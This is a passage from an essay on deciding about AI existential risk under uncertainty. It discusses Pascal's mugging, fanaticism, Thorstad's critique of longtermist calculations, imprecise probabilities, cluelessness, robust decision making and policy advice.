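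His result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a detailed reply to Karnofsky, notes that a bell curve makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10^22 times less likely than the mean. For a value 1,000 standard deviations away, the factor is a 1 followed by about 217,000 zeros, and nobody knows enough about the world to be that sure. The reply also argues that such an extreme prior would have led to false predictions in the past. The eradication of smallpox is one example, since the people who led it did far more than 1,000 times as much good as most of us ever will.

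A prior with heavier tails allows for a few such cases. A Cauchy distribution, for example, has a hump in the middle like the bell curve's but gives about one action in 3,000 a value above 1,000. With this prior, the claim of 1,000, with an error of 1,000, shrinks to about 0.95. This is nearly a thousand times Karnofsky's answer but still only about a thousandth of the claim. A claim of a million also shrinks to about 0.95, so the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. With even heavier tails, bigger claims would again produce bigger estimates.

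Toby Ord, commenting on the essay, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates but denied that a bell curve suits cases like the mugging. He also pointed out that Karnofsky had refuted only a careless way of calculating expected value, not expected value itself. Both points seem right. Karnofsky himself thinks the correct prior is usually too hard to write down and prefers to rely on intuition, so other people cannot check the size of his adjustment. As with the correction for flawed arguments, nobody should apply this adjustment to a credence that already allows for the same doubts, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI.

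### Fanaticism

Even when every estimate is correct, maximizing expected value can lead to a strange preference for tiny chances of enormous benefits over certain benefits. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 1,000 trillion lives has a higher expected value than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, then for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is big enough to give the gamble the higher expected value. Philosophers call the view that one should prefer such long shots "fanaticism".

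Refusing to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

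To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the swaps or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it rules out a swap like these however large the prize becomes, and they show what else such a theory implies. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and saves 1,000 people if it is. An engineer can make it save 10,000 instead, except that in 1% of the cases where it is switched on, it will save only 999. That is clearly an improvement. The engineer can then repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and saving one fewer person in that same 1% of cases. After 1,000 improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks that no number of lives can make up for the fall from 10% to 9.9% must reject at least one of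 the improvements.

The usual ways of being timid have their own problems. If value has an upper limit, the importance of helping people here depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. Ending extreme poverty might then be almost worthless because billions of happy people once lived in a distant galaxy. If you instead ignore all probabilities below some threshold, you will prefer a chance of creating one happy life to a slightly smaller chance of creating 10^80 happy lives when the threshold falls between the two chances.

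Hayden Wilkinson's "Indology" argument is a related objection. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to choose the safe option before researching how well people lived in ancient India, even though they know they would choose the long shot whatever they learned. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds that the general principles behind this argument and the one about distant galaxies also conflict with fanaticism, so neither argument settles the matter.

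Fanaticism also has troubling consequences. For fanatics, a gamble with endlessly growing prizes can be better than every prize it could yield, so whatever they won, they would want to give it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward for certain.

Calling an argument fanatical doesn't refute it, because every alternative also has consequences that are hard to believe. But the objection is a reason to ask whether the case for preventing extinction depends on tiny probabilities and astronomical numbers.

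### Thorstad's three mistakes

Thorstad accepts expected value for the sake of argument but objects to how longtermists do the arithmetic. His main example is Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumes that a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of 100 years each, and multiplies that by the 10^-8 reduction in risk.

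The mistake is to treat the risk over the whole billion years as the risk in one period. A billion years is ten million centuries, so if the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. That chance is as high as 10^-8 only if *r* is at most about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15% to 20%. Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction would therefore require making every century about 100,000 times safer than they think this one is, which no project that people could start today would do.

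A project that makes only this century safer is worth much less. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) presents a model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected total value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*, which is worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Even removing this century's risk completely is therefore worth only one extra century, because another danger will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards.

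We can apply this to Gowers's 0.1 points, assuming ten billion lives in each century:

| Risk in every century | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 million |
| 1% | 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 10 billion |

All of these are far below the 10^13 that Bostrom's population would give. People who are more pessimistic about the future should also value the reduction less. But 50 million lives is still six times Gowers's own figure, so the correction removes the astronomical numbers without weakening his argument.

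The other two mistakes Thorstad identifies are ignoring background risk and ignoring how populations change. To illustrate the first, he reworks a published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion on biosecurity, which he assumes would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. If that risk starts at 2% a century, the original method gives a cost of 12.5 cents for each year of life saved. Allowing for a total risk of 20% a century from all causes raises the cost to $50. If the spending protects only the present century, the cost rises to $250, more than the roughly $100 he gives for the best global health charities.

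Longtermists also tend to assume that the population will stay near the largest number the Earth or the galaxy could support. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries fewer than two. Geruso and Spears calculated that if the average settles at 1.66, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, compared with 50 quadrillion in MacAskill's illustration of humanity's future. Thorstad admits that birth rates could recover over such long periods, but sees little evidence that they will return to anything near the maximum.

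### A small chance of lasting safety

The model assumes that the risk never falls. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that advanced AI might make extinction almost impossible for billions of years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after surviving the present danger. Preventing extinction is then 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed, but with a population of at least 10^16, Gowers's 0.1 points would still save at least 10^11 lives in expectation.

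There are good reasons to doubt that extinction risk is constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that the risk of an asteroid impact returns every century, but humanity may have to survive the invention of superintelligent AI only once. A British government review of climate economics used a constant risk of 0.1% a year, which would leave humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The essay suggests a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure our long-term survival, but when a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, its author replied only that this was a subjective judgement.

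In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, published in December 2025, Thorstad objects that Bentham's Bulldog and the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell gave lasting safety a probability of around 1% without offering new evidence for it. The claim requires the risk to be very high now, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then to stay low for perhaps a billion years. Anyone can invent other dramatic futures, and Thorstad proposes one in which a dictator called Carol tortures everybody for a very long time. Most such stories must have tiny probabilities, because they can't all be true.

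Yetter-Chappell replied that he had used 1% only as an illustration. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* argued that calling the evidence for lasting safety "inconclusive", as Thorstad's paper did, isn't enough to dismiss it, since even an unlikely future can dominate an expected value. He also finds the dictator much less credible than lasting safety. He is right about the logic, and a 1% chance of lasting safety doesn't seem unreasonably high. But a population of 10^36 would also require people to settle the galaxy and to want very large numbers of descendants.

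Each further assumption with a 1% chance divides the result by 100. Four such assumptions would reduce Bostrom's 100 million lives to one. They would hardly affect the argument of Bentham's Bulldog, who starts from a possible 10^52 people and thinks that figure is too low. He adds that any chance of creating infinitely many happy people makes the expected value infinite. A reader objected that every other action also has some chance of leading to the same infinite outcome. All actions would then have infinite expected value, and we could no longer use the calculation to choose between them.

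### Large risks and small effects

Most people who worry about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities. Price (2023), a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection to this rule in general, but says it isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". As a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is 38,000 times that rate, and even Thorstad's 0.00002% for an AI catastrophe by 2070 is twice as high. These comparisons are loose, because the aviation rate is per flight and the forecasts cover decades.

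Price's argument shows that AI risk deserves attention if estimates like these are even roughly right, but whether a particular project is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. Thorstad quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that spending would save an expected 83,000 people alive today, at about $12,000 each. Malaria nets save a life for about $5,000. At this lower limit, AI safety spending saves lives for less money than malaria nets only if future people count too. If its effect were ten times as large, it would do so even counting only people alive today.

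On the same figures, one donor's $1,000 has about one chance in 100 billion of preventing the catastrophe. That is far below one in a million, the level at which the mathematician Émile Borel recommended ignoring a probability. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we should judge what society can achieve together. They note that wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive isn't fanatical, although the risk of dying on such a trip is only about one in a million. Judging the whole programme seems reasonable when many people are contributing to it, but then whether a probability counts as tiny depends on how we group people's actions.

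A project could also increase the risk. Safety research might make AI more useful and speed up its development, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. If a project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 0.01 points, or 830,000 lives saved. If these chances are reversed, the project increases expected deaths by 830,000.

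Gowers's 0.1% is a supposition, and neither he nor Tsimerman offers evidence that mathematicians can achieve it. Tsimerman expects that an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more, especially in the short term. Comparing the two would require knowing how much each would change the probability of extinction, but the surveys and tournaments that produced the 10% and the 0.38% mostly asked how large the risk is. Some ways of choosing don't depend on a single probability, but they still require some idea of what each option would do.

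## How can one decide without trusting a single number?

Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 0.01% and 10%, and has no reason to favor any figure in that range, could give the whole range as their answer. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, a belief represented by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise probability for everything. You hold an opinion only where all the members agree.

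### When the evidence doesn't settle a number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues against imprecise probabilities but gives a good example of their appeal. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Nothing you know supports answering 54% rather than 40%.

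The philosopher James Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Isaac Levi, another philosopher, held that a precise number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" in such cases. In their view, even a perfect reasoner who had seen only those three objects could reasonably decline to give a precise number, so the difficulty isn't just that people are too slow or forgetful to work out the right one.

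A range is also different from being undecided at 50%. Suppose you can have £100 if the next object is toothpaste or £100 if a fair coin lands heads. If your credence in toothpaste is exactly 50%, raising the toothpaste prize to £101 is enough to make you choose it, but if your credence is a range from 10% to 80%, you are still undecided after the increase.

Evidence can still change a range of probabilities. Suppose researchers make a discovery that is ten times as likely if an AI catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That multiplies the odds by ten, so a range of 0.01% to 10% becomes about 0.1% to 53%. But a range of 0% to 100% would stay the same whatever they discovered. People who want to learn from evidence therefore have to use judgement to rule out some probabilities at the start.

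### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down free money. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%, and someone offers you two bets, one right after the other. You know about both in advance and learn nothing about the weather in between.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
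| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

If your credence were precise, you would take bet A whenever that credence was below 60% and bet B whenever it was above 40%, so you would always take at least one. With the range, bet A's expected value could be anywhere from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B's anywhere from −$7.50 to $10. Refusing either bet on its own seems reasonable, but if you refuse both, you give up a certain $5. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

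Elga considers several solutions. You could bet as if your credence were the midpoint, 45%, but then you would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as a precise credence. You could instead plan to accept bet B whenever you refuse bet A. Elga replies that the possible winnings from bet B are the same whether or not anyone offered you bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

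Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and the philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich found that the problem can be avoided by choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Someone who follows this rule can see that if they accept bet A, they will also accept bet B and gain a certain $5, and that if they refuse bet A, they will also refuse bet B and get nothing, so they accept both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that this rule escapes his argument.

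The rule can require people to pay to avoid information, an odd consequence that Elga also mentions. Suppose you know nothing about a claim. Someone who knows whether it is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side, and paints over everything else. They toss the coin and offer you a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before you look, heads has a 50% chance and the bet is worth $2.50. After you look, the coin landed heads if and only if the statement facing you is true, and your credence in that statement ranges from 0% to 100%. The bet's lowest expected value is now −$10, so you refuse it. Knowing this in advance, you would pay up to $2.50 not to look.

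Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't help anyone choose a number. He says the same evidence might permit several precise probabilities, so one perfectly rational person could give AI catastrophe 0.01% and another could give it 10%. The easiest practical way to avoid his trap is to look at related choices together, because every probability in the range favours taking both bets over taking neither.

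### One choice under three rules

Suppose a catastrophe would do £1 trillion of damage, its probability is somewhere between 0.01% and 10%, and a safety measure would halve that probability. The measure is worth £500 billion multiplied by the probability, or anywhere from £50 million to £50 billion. A government could use the midpoint of the range, choose the option with the best worst case, or act only if the measure is worth more than it costs at every probability in the range.

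| Cost of the measure | Worth it if the risk is above | Midpoint (5%) | Best worst case | Every probability agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 million | 0.004% | act | act | act |
| £10 billion | 2% | act | act | don't act |
| £40 billion | 8% | don't act | act | don't act |
| £100 billion | 20% | don't act | don't act | don't act |

The rules agree on the cheapest and the most expensive measures, so a government doesn't need a precise probability to decide on those. They disagree on the two in between, where each rule has a weakness.

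The midpoint depends almost entirely on the top of the range. If the government lowered the bottom from 0.01% to one in a billion, the midpoint would still be about 5%. The midpoint also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale it is about 0.3%, and at that probability the measure is worth only £1.6 billion.

Choosing the option with the best worst case means ignoring everything except the top of the range, so whoever gives the most frightening estimate controls the decision. The rule does describe how many people behave. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because blue would have to be both less likely and more likely than red. The worst-case rule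 fits both. But people may also choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

Requiring a change to be justified at every probability in the range favours the status quo. The £10 billion measure is justified at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so a government that hasn't adopted it would do nothing. If the measure were already law, the same rule would keep it in place, because repealing it would not be justified at the top of the range.

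### Possibilities nobody has thought of

All three rules assume that someone can list what might happen. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. When Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth, he couldn't assign any probability to heat from radioactivity, because nobody had thought of it.

Adding a category called "something else" only partly accounts for possibilities people haven't thought of. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) points out that if people knew which possibilities they were missing, they could give them some probability. Without knowing, they can still guess how often they will meet something inexplicable and whether it will be good or bad, but they can't say what the world would look like afterwards. A government that assigns a 2% probability to unknown dangers therefore can't calculate whether its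 safety measure would make those dangers better or worse.

Assigning probabilities may even be the wrong place to start, because people have limited time to divide between finding possibilities and judging how likely they are. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* gives the example of somebody at a poker table who has never heard of card games. An experienced player benefits from calculating the odds of an opponent's hand, but this person would do better to ask what the rules are. The essay expresses doubt that anyone understands the development of AI well enough for most forecasts of it to be useful. That doubt seems too strong for forecasts of next year's test scores, which have been fairly accurate, but more reasonable for forecasts of what happens after AI surpasses people at everything.

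A newly discovered possibility can also reverse a decision. Suppose someone realises that the £10 billion measure might push AI development towards less careful companies, raising the risk from 10% to 12%. The worst case with the measure is then a loss of £130 billion, compared with £100 billion without it. Under the worst-case rule, the decision changes from acting to not acting, and another discovery could change it back.

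### Cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two versions of this problem in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. If you help someone across a road, you slightly change the timing of the traffic, and eventually which people meet and which children are born. One of those children could become a dictator, but so could a child who would have been born if you had walked on. You have no reason to think either is more likely, so you can treat these effects as cancelling out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't think it is a serious problem.

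Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. Paying for malaria nets saves children's lives, but it also affects the size of later populations, and there are arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The arguments aren't symmetric, so one can't assume they cancel. Many measures against AI risk raise the same difficulty. Slowing AI development might give researchers time to make it safe, or it might let less careful developers take the lead.

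*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) extends the argument to the aim of doing whatever is best for everyone who will ever live, anywhere. To prefer one action with that aim, you need a reason to expect its total consequences to be better. But some of the consequences have never occurred to anyone, and the others are too vague to value. "AI takes over", for instance, covers an enormous variety of futures. DiGiovanni concludes that the expected values of any two actions are so imprecise that neither action is better and the two aren't equal.

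DiGiovanni argues that there is no reason to expect unknown consequences to cancel out exactly, the way they do in the road example, because discovering one new consideration should change what you expect from the rest. People trying to improve the distant future have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions, and will probably find more.

The conclusion covers every pair of actions, so on these grounds giving money to a hospital is no better than burning it. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a question's difficulty does not mean that nobody could form a reasonable judgement about it, however carefully they looked. In the 2019 discussion *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a commenter named Halstead argued that similar reasoning would apply to purely selfish decisions, yet Halstead had no intention of walking blindly into the road.

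DiGiovanni answers that people understand how traffic injures pedestrians and have a long record of crossing roads successfully, but have neither advantage when judging effects on the whole future. This explains the road case but doesn't settle the many decisions that fall between the two, including most of those about extinction. DiGiovanni's test is whether a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and people will disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

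The argument also applies only to people who count every consequence. DiGiovanni accepts that honesty, compassion and other values can still guide us. A government that wants to keep its living citizens alive doesn't need to know whether life in space colonies would be happy, but it still has to judge whether slowing AI would make its citizens safer.

### Testing policies against many futures

Robust decision making is a method of searching for policies that do tolerably well across a wide range of futures, instead of the best policy for the most likely one. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a few policies and use a computer to test each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions that make a policy fail, change the policy to cope with them, and test it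 again. They wait until the end to ask how likely those conditions are.

To see how this works on a small scale, take the £10 billion measure again and add a third policy. The government spends £1 billion watching for signs of danger and adopts the measure only if it gets a clear warning. Suppose that if the risk is really 10%, a warning has an 80% chance of coming in time, and that there are no false alarms. The table gives the expected cost of each policy, including damage, in billions of pounds:

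| Policy | Risk is 0.01% | Risk is 1% | Risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Adopt the measure now | 10.05 | 15 | 60 |
| Watch, then adopt after a warning | 1.1 | 11 | 69 |

Watching is never the cheapest policy, but it is at most £9 billion worse than the cheapest. Doing nothing can be £40 billion worse, and adopting the measure now can be almost £10 billion worse. Analysts call this difference "regret", and many studies of this kind choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

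If the chance of the warning coming in time is below about 78%, adopting the measure now has the smallest maximum regret. Soares doubts that AI will give people a warning they can use, so he would reject the policy of watching, while Carlsmith might accept it. They no longer have to agree on the probability of catastrophe, but they do have to agree on the chance of a timely warning, which is almost as hard to estimate.

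Analysts also have to choose which futures to include. Leaving one out has the same effect on the decision as calling it impossible, and adding an absurd one can rule out a good policy. A computer can generate thousands of combinations of the conditions people give it, but it won't reveal a condition missing from the model.

### Scenario planning

Scenario planning relies more on imagination. A group writes a few detailed and very different accounts of the future, usually without probabilities, and asks what it would do in each. Harford recounts a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book *Scenarios* about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power but hadn't seriously considered what kinds of machine would supply it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have left them unprepared for laptops and games consoles. Harford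 thinks they should have thrown away their graphs and "hired a science-fiction writer". He doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI.

His example shows why a number isn't enough. If two people both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, one might be thinking of an engineered virus and the other of a gradual loss of political control, which call for different precautions. But a company that imagined both mainframes and laptops would still have to decide how many of each to build. People also tend to overestimate the probability of detailed stories like these scenarios, so scenarios are better for finding possibilities and precautions than for judging probabilities.

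### Reporting confidence separately

A probability doesn't show how good the evidence for it is, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses two scales. Its likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability. For example, "very likely" means at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. Its confidence terms, from "very low" to "very high", depend on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

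The panel's 2021 report used both for sea level. With very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because scientists don't understand ice-sheet collapse well enough. Coastal planners could use the likely range for a car park and the two-metre figure for a nuclear power station.

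Forecasters could do the same for extinction. The 2022 tournament's estimate for natural causes, about 0.004%, deserves far more confidence than its estimates for AI. Forecasters would still need to give numbers as well as words, because the superforecasters' estimates for natural causes and for AI both count as "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, even though the AI estimate is almost 90 times higher.

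Confidence in an estimate matters most when people can wait or learn more, because poor evidence is then a reason to fund research first or choose a policy that is easy to reverse.

### What should governments do?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments address existential risk from AI with policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. In their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they favour research on risks, monitoring of AI failures, and resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, better defences against cyberattacks would be worth having even if AI could never threaten humanity.

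This advice is good but limited. People who give very different probabilities can all follow it, but a policy that is worthwhile even at negligible risk must be cheap or have other benefits. In the earlier example, even the £20 million measure would fail this test if the risk were one in a million, because it would be worth only £500,000. Applying the test to every policy leads to the same choices as assuming that the risk is negligible. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked why governments shouldn't also make sure that their policies would help if the risk is high.

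The same reader raised a harder problem. If nobody can estimate existential risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. They could still oppose restrictions because the drawbacks are certain and the benefits aren't, but that is a weaker claim than saying restrictions are unnecessary.

Deciding on a costly measure requires judging how likely the danger is. The judgement can be rough, since a government considering the £10 billion measure needs to decide only whether the risk is above or below 2%. A government that refuses to give a number and weighs only the money still makes that judgement implicitly when it adopts or rejects the measure.

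A government also has to know what precautions a probability estimate assumes. Another reader of the essay used asteroids to explain this. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it. If they were certain to succeed, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the mission for that reason. To decide whether to pay for the mission, a government needs to know the risk without it, which astronomers can calculate. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. Two forecasters who both say 1% may be assuming very different amounts of safety work, and a government that cut safety spending because of their forecasts could make both forecasts wrong.
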